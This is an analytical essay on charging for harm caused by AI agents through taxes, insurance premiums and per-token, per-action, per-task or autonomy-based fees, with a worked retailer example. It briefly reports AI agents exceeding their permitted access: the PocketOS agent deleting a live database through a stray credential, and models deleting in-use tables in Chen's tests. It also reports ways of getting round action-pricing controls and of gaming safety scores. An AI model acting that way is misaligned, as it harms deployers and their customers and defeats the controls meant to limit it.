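Insurers can treat customers differently more easily than a tax law can. They can ask about the confirmation step and offer a discount to a retailer that has it. A tax law can do something similar, and Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for firms whose systems score well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They also warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk. The same tests can mislead an insurer, but the insurer has to pay the resulting claims.

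Premiums pay victims who have valid claims, after the insurer has taken its loading. Revenue from a fee goes into the general budget unless the law reserves it for a purpose, as Faivre and Cen note. Where the money goes doesn't affect deterrence, because the retailer drops the same tasks whether its $15,000 goes to injured customers or to road repairs, but it matters a lot to a customer who has lost $2,000. Even a government that reserved the money for victims might struggle to pay it out, because the fee covers harm to people who never came forward.

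A fee has practical advantages. It can reach deployers that insurers refuse to cover. Governments already have offices that collect and audit taxes, and most firms know how to file a return. Faivre and Cen add that in the United States, Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while other bills often need a larger one in the Senate. But they expect well-funded AI companies to lobby for exemptions, while the people a tax is meant to help are scattered and harder to organise.

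Some harms may be unsuitable for a fee even if they are measurable. Faivre and Cen give privacy loss and discrimination as examples, because charging for either implies that some amount of it is acceptable if paid for. If an agent rejects job applicants because of their race, most people would want the employer to stop using it, however large the fee.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

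The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on the expected harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies what happens to Pigouvian taxes when developers are more optimistic than regulators and the regulators can't tell by how much.

The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer sells its AI system to some or all of the population. Each user benefits, but the system may harm everyone, and the harm grows with the number of users. A limited release can reveal how serious the harm is, and a larger one is more likely to do so. In the second period, the developer either sells to everybody or withdraws the product. Without intervention, the developer sells too widely because it ignores the harm to other people.

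A government could tax the harm after it happens. If the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the risk, the developer expects to pay for all the damage and decides as the regulator would. A more optimistic developer expects a smaller bill and takes more risk. A developer that is certain its product is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the tax has no effect on its decision.

The government could instead tax expected harm in advance, using the regulator's own estimate, so that the developer owes the same amount whatever it believes about the risk. This mostly solves the problem in the second period, but not in the first-period trial. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a full release, so it values the trial too highly and wants to include too many people. The regulator could correct for this with a higher tax if it knew how optimistic the developer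 was. But if the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism, because pessimists pay less. A single rate for all developers will be too low for some and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose direct control in two stages. The regulator first either allows an immediate full release or requires a trial with a maximum number of users. After the trial, it either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In the model, this produces the best outcome without anyone having to learn what the developer believes. Unlike a tax on realised harm, it also works when the developer can't pay for large damages.

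This approach has precedents. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced trials of new financial products with limited numbers of customers, and more than fifty regulators have since done the same. In the 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the risks.

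The result that Pigouvian taxes fail applies only to taxes that rise in proportion to the number of licences sold. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that confiscates the developer's revenue if the developer departs from the approved number would work as well as direct control. In their model, even a proportional tax leads to the right second-period decision when beliefs are private, if the regulator sets it at zero for a beneficial product and takes all the revenue from a harmful one. The model measures success by society's beliefs about the risk, so the policies it favours do not protect against a regulator who is wrong.

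The model helps to show why the timing of a charge matters for deployers. Suppose the invented retailer believes that its agent makes a costly mistake once in 200,000 tasks, when the true rate is once in 50,000. If it pays for accidents afterwards, it expects to pay at most one cent per task, so it will run tasks that earn it two cents even though each causes four cents of harm on average. Charging a four-cent fee before each task prevents this. A four-cent premium would do so only if insurance were compulsory, because the retailer would otherwise decline the cover as overpriced.

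A trial would help less with an agent like this one. An agent that makes a costly mistake once in 50,000 tasks has about an 82 per cent chance of making none in a trial of 10,000, so the regulator would usually learn little about the four cents.

### Proposed taxes on AI

Most proposals to tax AI have aims other than pricing agents' mistakes. Faivre and Cen distinguish between taxes that discourage harm, taxes that redistribute AI's gains and costs, and taxes that pay for oversight. They closely examine two harms, job losses and the strain that data centres put on local water and electricity supplies. They compare taxes on tokens, computing time, electricity, water and unusually high profits without recommending one over the others. A token tax, for example, would charge for using a finished model but would miss most of the computing used to train it.

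The best-known token tax proposal is meant to raise revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments could fund themselves if AI replaced much human work and wage tax revenue shrank. They propose, in part, taxing AI-generated tokens that people buy for their own use, as value-added tax does with other goods. They would exempt businesses because a revenue tax on what firms use in production makes the economy less productive. They state that they do not analyse taxes meant to correct harm.

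This tax would charge a person chatting with an AI system at home but not the invented retailer, because the retailer uses its agent's 20 billion tokens to run a business. A tax on harm should do nearly the reverse, since an agent with access to other people's records and money is much more likely to harm outsiders than a chatbot used by one person at home. A government could have both taxes, but it should not expect a token tax on households to make deployers more careful.

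*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tax based on harm. The proposal would treat an autonomous AI system as a separate legal person, place it in its own company, and tax its income at a rate that rises with its score on a harm index. The index could measure how often the system invents facts or how much copyrighted work it uses. The owner would score the system, and the tax authority would audit the score. Ideally, the tax would raise no revenue, because owners would have eliminated the harm.

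Unlike a flat fee per task, this tax rewards precautions, since a safer system gets a better score and a lower rate. But taxing income is a strange way to charge for harm. The retailer's customer-service agent sells nothing, so it may have no income to tax even if it sends many refunds to the wrong people. If the retailer assigned it income, a more profitable agent would be taxed more than a less profitable one that did the same harm.

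Putting the system in its own company also weakens liability. Avi-Yonah and colleagues expect owners to separate a risky system from their other assets to limit their liability, as companies did with asbestos. Such a company would be judgment-proof by design, so the tax would have to make up for the weakened liability.

In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah describes an agent that has its own bank account and is instructed to maximise the balance by lawful means. It would avoid causing harm so that it pays less tax. This works only if the agent notices that its behaviour affects its later tax bill and doesn't find a way to improve its score without behaving better. Avi-Yonah worries most about who would set the scores. He would prefer an outside agency because he thinks scoring would give the tax authority too much power.

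*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes an earlier proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bornstein and Bedi object that this would unfairly penalise centres that use clean power and might push companies to relocate. The charge addresses pollution from generating electricity, so it would be the same for a harmless agent as for a dangerous one that used as much electricity.

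Bornstein and Bedi also suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model caused no safety problems for a set period. This would give even an optimistic firm something to lose, and the government would already hold the money when an accident happened. But the hypothetical small shop could not deposit more than its $100,000, so a deposit would deter it no more than the threat of losing everything it owns.

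### Charges per dose, barrel, megawatt and trip

Governments have charged for risk by the unit in several other industries, often to build a fund for victims rather than to change behaviour. Since 1988 the United States has taxed manufacturers on each dose of certain vaccines to compensate the few people the vaccines injure. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they must apply to the compensation programme before they can sue the manufacturer.

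The vaccine tax initially varied with the expected cost of injuries. It was $4.56 for a dose of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The new tax is simpler, but a manufacturer that develops a safer vaccine against the same diseases now pays the same tax as before. A flat fee per agent task would have the same weakness. The comparison is limited because vaccination also protects other people, and Congress did not want to discourage it.

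Revenue from the American tax on oil also goes into a fund, which covers clean-up and damage when the party responsible for a spill is unknown or can't pay. The tax began at five cents a barrel in 1990 and had reached nine cents by 2017. The rate does not depend on how strong the ship is. The tax did not have to encourage stronger ships, because the law that set up the present system also required new tankers to have double hulls and made the party responsible for a spill pay first, up to a limit. This is close to the combination Shavell recommends, with a direct safety rule added.

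When a public fee is the only price on a risk, it can fail to reward most precautions, as happened with American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to cover up to $500 million of damage from a reactor accident beyond the operator's private insurance. In return, it charged $30 a year for each megawatt of heat the reactor was licensed to produce. A 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000, regardless of how well it was run or how many people lived nearby. Operators had other reasons to be careful, including safety regulation and the risk of losing an expensive plant, but they could lower the fee only by having a smaller reactor. Trout's proposal for a government indemnity fee for AI would have to avoid this problem.

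There is better evidence that a charge can change how much people do. In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of a congestion charge, which was close to a textbook Pigouvian tax because each additional car slows down the others. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday, with the highest price at rush hour. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent compared with the year before, according to the transport economist Jonas Eliasson, who helped evaluate the trial. When the charge stopped at the end of July, much of the traffic returned. Traffic fell again after the charge was brought back permanently in August 2007. Fuel prices or the weather are unlikely to explain changes that followed the same dates as the charge.

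Stockholm's drivers knew the congestion charge before they set out, and many could take a bus or travel at another time. The hypothetical retailer would also know its fee in advance, but a fee of 1.5 cents would stop only tasks worth less than that to the retailer. If most of its million tasks each save a dollar of staff time, the fee would hardly reduce the agent's workload. That would be the right result, because those tasks are worth far more than the harm they cause.

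## Choosing whether to charge by token, action, task or autonomy level

The invented retailer's agent causes $40,000 of expected harm a year. An insurer or a government could collect that sum by charging $2 per million tokens, $0.004 per tool call, $0.04 for each action that changes a customer's record or money, or $0.04 per task. The choice of exposure unit, the thing counted to set the charge, matters only once the retailer changes how it runs the agent.

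Suppose the retailer has the agent reread the order before changing a record and compare it with the planned change. This check doubles the tokens used, adds five tool calls that only read data, and cuts incidents from twenty a year to ten. If the model provider charges 50 cents per million tokens, the extra tokens cost one cent per task and the check prevents two cents of harm, so the retailer should add it.

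| Unit in the invented example | Units a year before the step | Rate | Charge before | Charge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 20 billion | $2 per million | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Tool call | 10 million | $0.004 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Action that changes a record or money | 1 million | $0.04 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Task | 1 million | $0.04 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected harm | | | $40,000 | $20,000 |

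Harm falls by $20,000 while the token charge rises by $40,000. A retailer that pays by the token would spend five cents more per task, one cent for the provider and four for the charge, so it would leave the step out. A charge per tool call also discourages the step, but less. The charges per record-changing action and per task don't change, which is better, but as with the earlier confirmation step, the retailer gains nothing until someone lowers its rate.

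### Charging by the token

Tokens are the easiest unit to count because model providers already bill for them. But they measure how much an agent reads and writes, and harm depends mostly on what it does. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database with one command. If that command took 200 tokens, a charge of $2 per million tokens would come to $0.0004. Summarising a 100,000-token contract would cost at least $0.20, or 500 times as much.

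A token charge also gives deployers a reason to cut reading that helps an agent avoid harmful mistakes, such as rechecking the refund policy or a customer's earlier messages. The incentive would be strong in the invented example, where the charge is four times the retailer's bill from the model provider. Token taxes meant to raise revenue, like Korinek and Lockwood's, do not have to track harm.

The insurer could correct for the checking step by lowering the rate. With 40 billion tokens and $20,000 of harm, the right rate is 50 cents per million tokens, a quarter of the old one. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the providers' usage data would measure only volume and the rate would depend on the system's design, safeguards and performance test scores. This seems workable for an agent that does the same job the same way each month, because its tokens will roughly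 follow its tasks. But a deployer that doubles its tokens to be careful pays double until the insurer changes the rate.

### Charging by the action

Most agent actions carry little risk of harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A flat charge per call would therefore raise more than 99 per cent of its revenue from reversible actions. If all the harm came from the other 0.8 per cent, those calls should be charged at 125 times the flat rate and the rest should be free.

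Whether an action can be reversed is an imperfect guide to how much harm it causes. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which usually does no harm. A reversible mistake can still be expensive. Railway recovered the PocketOS data, but the loss had already disrupted the rental firms' weekend.

Charging only for actions that change a record or move money is an improvement, but a corrected postcode incurs the same charge as a $2,000 refund. Deployers also have an incentive to batch their changes, since one call can update a single record or ten thousand.

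*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes software that sits between the agent and its tools and prices each action before it runs. The software sorts actions into seven classes by their effects, which it takes from the tool's technical specification rather than the agent's description. Each class has a safe default, which the software carries out when the agent cannot afford the action it requested.

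| Chen's class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order | Run it as requested |
| Additive write | Add an internal note | Run it as requested |
| Monetary, low | Issue a small coupon | Run it as requested |
| Modifying write | Change an address | Work out the change and record it, without applying it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Monetary, high | Pay a refund above a fixed cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
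| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

The deployer starts with a fixed budget. Actions in the first three classes use none of it. For any other action, the software estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default would, then adds a safety margin to get a quote. If the quote fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a permission for that one action. Just before execution, it checks that the data have not changed since the quote. If the invented retailer had a budget of 1,000 and each large refund drew a quote of 400, two refunds would go through and the third would wait for a member of staff.

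The budget is a reserve, which is capital that somebody sets aside in case of losses. Deducting a quote does not compensate a victim, and the scheme does not specify who will. A reserve is also much larger than a premium needs to be, because a premium starts from the average loss, while Chen sets the reserves so that total losses have at least a 95 per cent probability of never exceeding them during the run. The method does this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure among the actions.

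That would be very expensive for the retailer. The 5 per cent, spread over a million priced actions, allows each action only a 1 in 20 million chance of exceeding its reserve. The agent makes a $2,000 mistake far more often than that, once in 50,000 actions, so every action would need the full $2,000 in reserve, for a total of $2 billion. An insurer that pooled the same actions and held $60,000 could pay for thirty incidents, enough for nearly 99 years out of 100 if the incidents were independent. Chen's method looks better suited to short jobs with a few high-stakes actions, which are what the experiments test.

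### How much reserve different jobs need

Chen tried the scheme in four settings and measured the smallest budget that let the agent do half of what it asked to do. In three of the settings, Chen weighted the actions by seriousness. A simulated refund desk needed 289 units of reserve. Published records of agents handling online retail orders needed 576, and airline bookings 1,014. A database that agents were cleaning up needed 6,457, about 22 times as much as the refund desk. In one passage, Chen puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but also reports that the agents got 55 per cent of what they asked for at that budget, which fits the lower figure.

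Chen attributes the order to how hard the worst actions in each setting are to undo. That is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on the losses assigned to each setting. Deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,400, nearly all of the database figure, while a cap limited the amounts at the refund desk. The spread is good evidence that one flat price per action would fit different jobs badly, but it is not an estimate of how much riskier databases are than refunds.

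The database results also show that a reserve budget works more like a permission than a price. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs at different budgets. At budgets up to 6,250 units, no run deleted a table, and the average loss was at most $227. At 6,500 units, 53 per cent of runs deleted one, and the average loss rose to $947. In a separate live test of three models on a real database, a budget of 500 prevented losses in all thirty runs. With a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted an in-use table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The same budget therefore exposed the deployer to different losses depending on the model.

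Charging per action gives people a reason to redefine the action. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and did not go through. Ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 with no reserve, because each fell under the cap. Chen's remedy is to add up what one merchant gives one customer over a period and charge 1.5 times everything above $50, which again comes to 675. The software must also price the whole bundle before releasing any of it, or the first few coupons will get through. In another test, a general-purpose database call contained a command to delete a table. The software classified it as an external commitment, required 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run. Chen fixed this by making the software check the contents of such calls.

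All this makes actions much harder to count than tokens. Somebody has to describe every tool to the software and keep the descriptions up to date. The software also prices only the actions that pass through it, and Chen's scheme does not protect against stolen or stray credentials, so the PocketOS agent could have bypassed the software.

### Charging by the task

The cost of an action also depends on whose data it touches. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore prices a whole task. It bases the price on what the customer has at stake and on the task's trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages and tool calls.

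Their software sorts each tool call into a class such as read, write, message or delete, and then rates it on five scales: how hard it would be to undo (*α*), how much it could affect (*β*), how uncertain the agent is (*γ*), when in the task it comes (*δ*), and how clearly the record would tie a loss to it (*ε*). The score for one action is

*r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)*

where the *w*s are weights for the type of work and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because *α* multiplies everything else, an action that only reads data scores zero. The score for the whole trace, *R*, blends the average action score with the average of the worst ones, so that a single dangerous step still counts among many harmless ones.

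The probability of a loss is then *p = σ(aR + b)*, with *a* and *b* fitted to data from the same type of work. Multiplying *p* by the size of the loss, after the deductible and the policy limit, and by a discount for losses that are hard to prove gives the expected claim, E[*L*]. The premium is

*P = (1 + λ)E[L] + η × CVaR₉₅(L)*

where *λ* is a loading on the expected claim, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and *η* is the weight on those cases.

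Xu and colleagues work through a ten-step example in which an agent repairs date-handling code and then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Eight steps score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the migration scores 0.621, which gives *R* = 0.29 and a 22.1 per cent chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding 5 per cent of that, 30 per cent of an $18,327 tail figure and $50 for administration brings the premium to $12,324. Few firms would pay that for one migration when, on the paper's assumptions, an engineer could review it for $80, so the premium is more useful as a reason to stop and check the migration than as a price.

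A charge should also influence whether a customer runs the task at all, but a trace only becomes available after that decision. Xu and colleagues suggest setting a starting price based on the usual risk of that type of task, then raising or lowering it with each step. They would also stop customers from avoiding the higher price by halting and restarting just before a dangerous step.

A model provider may know how many calls an agent made but not how many tasks it completed. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group the separate requests that reach its public interface into sessions. The task count would have to come from the deployer or from whoever supplies the finished agent. If the invented retailer reported its own tasks, it could lower its bill under a flat charge per task by counting everything a customer asked for in one day as a single task.

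### Flat prices and trace prices compared

Xu and colleagues tested their trace price on 25,000 simulated tasks from four kinds of customer, whose average assets ranged from $2,000 for those who mainly had agents look things up to $250,000 for financial operations. Charging the same price for every task produced an average error of $17,700 relative to the expected loss, compared with $569 for the trace price.

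They also tested what they call usage-based pricing, which sets a separate rate for each combination of customer type and task. In the simulation it did better than the flat price and worse than the trace price. On real coding traces, they set prices without data from one customer type and then tested them on that type. Usage-based pricing had no rate for the excluded type and used the overall average instead, so its error for coding customers was $4,067, the same as the flat price's, compared with $271 for the trace price. Despite its name, this method doesn't count tokens, calls or tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how well a metered charge would do.

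Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. This led to severe adverse selection, as the low-risk customers left, the remaining pool became mostly financial customers, and the premium rose towards the cost of covering them.

An insurer could prevent much of the overpayment and underpayment by charging a separate rate for each type of work, without reading any traces. The simulation assumes average claims of $75,200 for financial tasks, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents, with an overall average of $19,900. The overpayments and underpayments match the gaps between these averages.

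### How much of the low error is built in

The $569 comes largely from how Xu and colleagues built the simulation. For each task, the program draws a hidden probability of failure, calculates the correct price from it, and creates the trace by adding a little random noise to it. The trace therefore contains a close approximation of the probability that determines the correct price, and the flat price doesn't use the trace. The rank correlation between the probability estimated from the trace and the true one was 0.948, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

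Real traces were far less informative. On 5,000 recorded coding tasks, the trace model ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network given the sequence of tools reached 67.6 per cent. The score *R* alone reached 54.8 per cent, and the premium as written would do no better because the formula for *p* keeps the tasks in the same order as *R*. Failing a coding task is also a poor stand-in for harming someone, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

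The result is fragile even within the simulation. An appendix reports an average error of about $4,300 when the price comes from a regression on the trace features. This is 83 per cent lower than the flat price's error, but more than seven times the $569 error.

Nobody knows what losses the real coding traces would have caused, so Xu and colleagues calculated them by rule. The prices use many of the same scores and asset values as the calculated losses. For customers who only look things up, the trace price differed from the calculated loss by an average of $10, which mainly shows that one formula can reproduce another that uses many of the same inputs.

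An expert audit meant to check those rules accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. But the second reviewer worked from a sheet with the suggested answers filled in, which makes agreement more likely. The appendix reports 92.7 per cent agreement on the risk category. The audit rated the reason for the loss as fully justified in only 53.7 per cent of cases and partly justified in the rest. Reviewers can judge whether a label is reasonable, but they can't confirm that a loss labelled $5,000 would have been that amount.

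Xu and colleagues describe their results as evidence about which pricing methods do better, not as rates an insurer could charge. They varied the assumed losses and costs 500 times, within limits, and the ranking of methods mostly held. I would trust the finding that a flat price does worse than one based on the customer and the type of work, because firms with more at stake plainly lose more. It is still unclear how much the trace adds to that.

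### What accurate prices leave undone

Accurate premiums did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. Xu and colleagues counted how often premiums covered claims and administrative costs, with no outside capital. When the weight on the worst cases was 0.3, premiums under their formula were sufficient in 23.8 per cent of simulated portfolios, against 1.7 per cent under an earlier formula that gave a discount for collateral. At a weight of 1.0, the figures were 79.8 and 4.5 per cent. Even with better risk estimates, the earlier formula charged too little for rare, large losses. But fewer customers bought cover at the safer premium. At a weight of 0.3, only 14.8 per cent did, compared with 57.4 per cent under the earlier formula with trace estimates.

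None of the prices reduced the losses themselves. Customers in these tests can turn down cover that costs too much, but the price does not change how they run their agents, so a premium can only move a loss from one party to another. Losses fell when the trace was used to trigger a check before a dangerous step, whenever the expected claim avoided was larger than the cost of the check. On 1,000 real coding traces, this rule cut the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses by 72 per cent, to $3,069, with checks on 18.8 per cent of tasks. Checking every deletion, database change and financial action cut that average only to $5,018 and required checks on 25.7 per cent of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers did as well as the trace rule but stepped in on 51.3 per cent of tasks.

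These losses come from the same rules as before, and Xu and colleagues also assume how much of a loss each check prevents. Still, the comparison suggests that an insurer with access to traces might do more good by paying for well-chosen checks than by refining the premium.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent by its traces only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of similar jobs. Part of their argument is statistical. Let *Δ* be the improvement in pricing that traces would bring with unlimited data, *d* the number of trace features, and *n* the number of past tasks. The insurer can count on an improvement of *Δ* minus an estimation error that grows roughly with √(*d* log *n* / *n*). The number of past tasks it needs therefore grows in proportion to *d*/*Δ*², so it needs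 about twice as many if the number of features doubles and four times as many if *Δ* halves.

A defined role limits *d*, because the agent has a known set of tools and a maximum number of steps. The hypothetical retailer's agent looks up orders, changes records and pays refunds, so a million past tasks would be a good guide to the next one. If the retailer also let the agent negotiate with suppliers, those tasks would reveal little about the new work.

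Xu and colleagues object to pricing insurance for a general-purpose agent on a short list of features that summarise its behaviour. They accept that such features might predict losses, but argue that a claims adjuster could not verify why a task fell into one risk group and not another, and that customers could not tell which activities the premium covered. They would leave open-ended exploration, and agents that set new goals for themselves, outside ordinary insurance.

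The theorem assumes that past and future tasks come from the same distribution, but a new model version can suddenly make that assumption false. Xu and colleagues would have the insurer reassess the risk after a major upgrade. The agent also has to be confined to its role in practice. The PocketOS agent seemed to have a defined role, a routine job in a test environment, but the stray credential gave it access to the live database.

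### Charging by level of autonomy

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that less human oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want. An insurer might therefore charge more for each task an agent completes without approval. To do so, it needs a scale of autonomy, but existing scales measure different things.

The best-known scale of autonomy levels is for cars. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by who drives and who must be ready to take over. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang at the University of Washington define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An insurer could write either kind of level into a contract because it describes how a system is supposed to work.

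On Anthropic's scale, Claude scores each tool call by how independently the agent appears to be acting at that moment, from 1 for following explicit instructions to 10 for operating independently. The invented retailer's agent pays refunds without an employee's approval, so the employee is at most an observer. Claude might still give a refund a low score if the agent was following a clear instruction.

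Supervision also changes after the contract begins. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default. Newer users switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. A deployer's statement to its insurer that people approve every action might therefore be true in January and wrong by summer. An insurer that looked only at the approval setting would miss that experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users.

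A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of tool calls by agents from companies other than Anthropic. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones, which are harder to supervise. Anthropic cannot see whether somebody reviews the work later. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so these shares may not apply to a customer-service agent.

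Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and risk often did not rise with autonomy. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A charge proportional to autonomy would be more than twice as high for the reminders as for the records. The risk scores are a model's judgement, not a count of losses, but it seems right to rank retrieving medical records as riskier than sending reminders.

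### When more autonomy is safer

One car insurance price already falls when software does more of the driving. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade (2026) announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50 per cent while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is on. Customers pay the normal rate for miles they drive themselves. The offer launched in Arizona, with Oregon to follow on 26 February, and required Tesla's Hardware 4.0 and recent firmware. With the customer's permission, Lemonade gets the mileage in each mode directly from Tesla, so counting the miles costs almost nothing.

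Customers on these policies pay a base rate plus a few cents per mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. If the 50 per cent cut applies only to the per-mile charge, the total bill falls by less than half. With a hypothetical base rate of $40 a month and a charge of five cents per mile, driving 1,000 miles in a month would cost $90 by hand and $65 with the software on throughout, a saving of 28 per cent.

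Lemonade justifies the discount with Tesla's figures, which show 52 per cent fewer crashes with the software overall, 14 per cent fewer on highways and 63 per cent fewer elsewhere. On those figures, a single discount is much too large for highway miles and slightly too small for other miles. The figures may also overstate the software's safety, since Tesla sells it and drivers may turn it on more where driving is easy.

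Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving software as a driver-assistance system. Lemonade's lower price therefore covers a person and a computer driving together, so it doesn't show that the car would be safer with nobody watching the road.

Lemonade prices both human and automated driving, whereas a charge on AI agents alone would leave human work unpriced. Suppose the invented retailer's staff, doing the same work by hand, made a $2,000 mistake once in 25,000 tasks. Their expected harm would be eight cents per task, twice the agent's four cents. Charging four cents for the agent and nothing for the staff would push some tasks back to people and increase the total harm. More autonomy raises expected harm only if the people it replaces would have done better, or would have caught mistakes that now go through.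 Requiring human approval adds cost without reducing harm if the approver accepts everything.

### A price list for the retailer

For an agent like the retailer's, it probably makes the most sense to charge for each action that changes a record or moves money, with a different rate for each class of action. Suppose 800,000 of the agent's million changes a year are edits to addresses and notes, which cause four of the twenty incidents, and the other 200,000 are payments, which cause sixteen. Charging one cent per edit and 16 cents per payment would raise the same $40,000. Reading would be free, so the checking step would add no charges. The insurer could then adjust the rates for safeguards and for how closely people supervise the agent, and halve them once it had confirmed that the checking step worked.

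Each extra class leaves the insurer with fewer incidents for setting each rate. If there are 20 incidents in a year, the true annual average could be anywhere from about 12 to 31. The edits had only four incidents, so their true average could be anywhere from one to ten, and the correct rate could be anywhere from a quarter of a cent to two and a half cents.

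## Estimating expected harm when there are few claims

The hypothetical retailer's error rate is uncertain even with twenty incidents a year, and few deployers would have that many. At the same rate, a firm whose agent handles 10,000 tasks a year would have an incident about once every five years. Most years would have no incidents, so the firm's insurer has to judge how strongly a clean record suggests a low error rate.

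### What a clean record proves

Suppose each task independently goes wrong with probability *p*. The chance of completing *n* tasks without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tasks without an incident, an insurer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an agent makes a costly mistake less than once in 50,000 tasks, the insurer needs 150,000 tasks without one. The retailer's agent handles that many in eight weeks, but the smaller firm would need fifteen years.

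A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that causes an average of one incident per 100,000 tasks is twice as safe as the standard requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 150,000 tasks without an incident. It would need an incident rate of about 1 in 1.4 million tasks to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

The rule also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent that misreads one refund policy may mishandle every refund under it. A long run without mistakes is then weaker evidence, because many of the tasks test the same thing.

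### How many claims a price needs

Actuaries traditionally let a customer's own record determine the price once it contains 1,082 claims, a standard they call full credibility. This standard requires a 90 per cent chance that the number of claims is within 5 per cent of its long-run average. When claims arrive at random, a count that averages *n* has a standard deviation of √*n*, so the requirement is 1.645√*n* ≤ 0.05*n*. The smallest *n* that meets it is (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

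With twenty incidents a year, the retailer would need 54 years to reach the 1,082 claims that a common actuarial standard requires before an insurer bases the price on the retailer's record alone. If only eight of the twenty customers notice and complain, it would need 135 years.

In the meantime, insurers take a weighted average of the customer's own record and the record of similar customers. Under the traditional rule, the weight on the customer's own record is √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims. After a year with twenty claims, the retailer's record would get a weight of 0.14, and the average for similar deployers would get 0.86. Hardly anyone has such an average for AI agents. Xu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no histories of settled claims against AI agents existed yet.

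Rare, large losses make the problem much worse. Suppose that once in ten million tasks, the retailer's agent also sends a large file of customer records to a stranger, and the customers lose $5 million in total. At a million tasks a year, this should happen about once a decade, which adds $500,000 a year to expected harm, or 50 cents per task. The everyday mistakes add $40,000 a year, or four cents per task, so the right charge is now 54 cents.

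The retailer's record would barely show this. There is a 37 per cent chance that a full decade passes without a leak, and an insurer that relied on a record with no leaks would charge four cents, less than a thirteenth of the right amount. By the rule of three, it takes 30 million tasks without a leak to show that leaks happen less than once in ten million tasks, and this agent would need thirty years to complete that many.

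The credibility standard also rises when claims vary in size. The number of claims needed is then 1,082 × (1 + *CV*²), where *CV* is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their mean. With many $2,000 claims and an occasional $5 million one, the retailer would need about 186,000 claims, which would take about 9,300 years to accumulate.

Pooling would solve this if an insurer covered many similar deployers. A thousand identical retailers, for example, would have about a hundred leaks a year. But few deployers have bought policies that name AI, and their agents differ in what they can reach. A retailer whose agent can open only one customer's record at a time may have almost no risk of a $5 million leak, so a premium based on the pooled average would be far too high for it.

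### Why waiting for data may not help

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and expanding as claims come in. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents. They cite measurements in which the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy.

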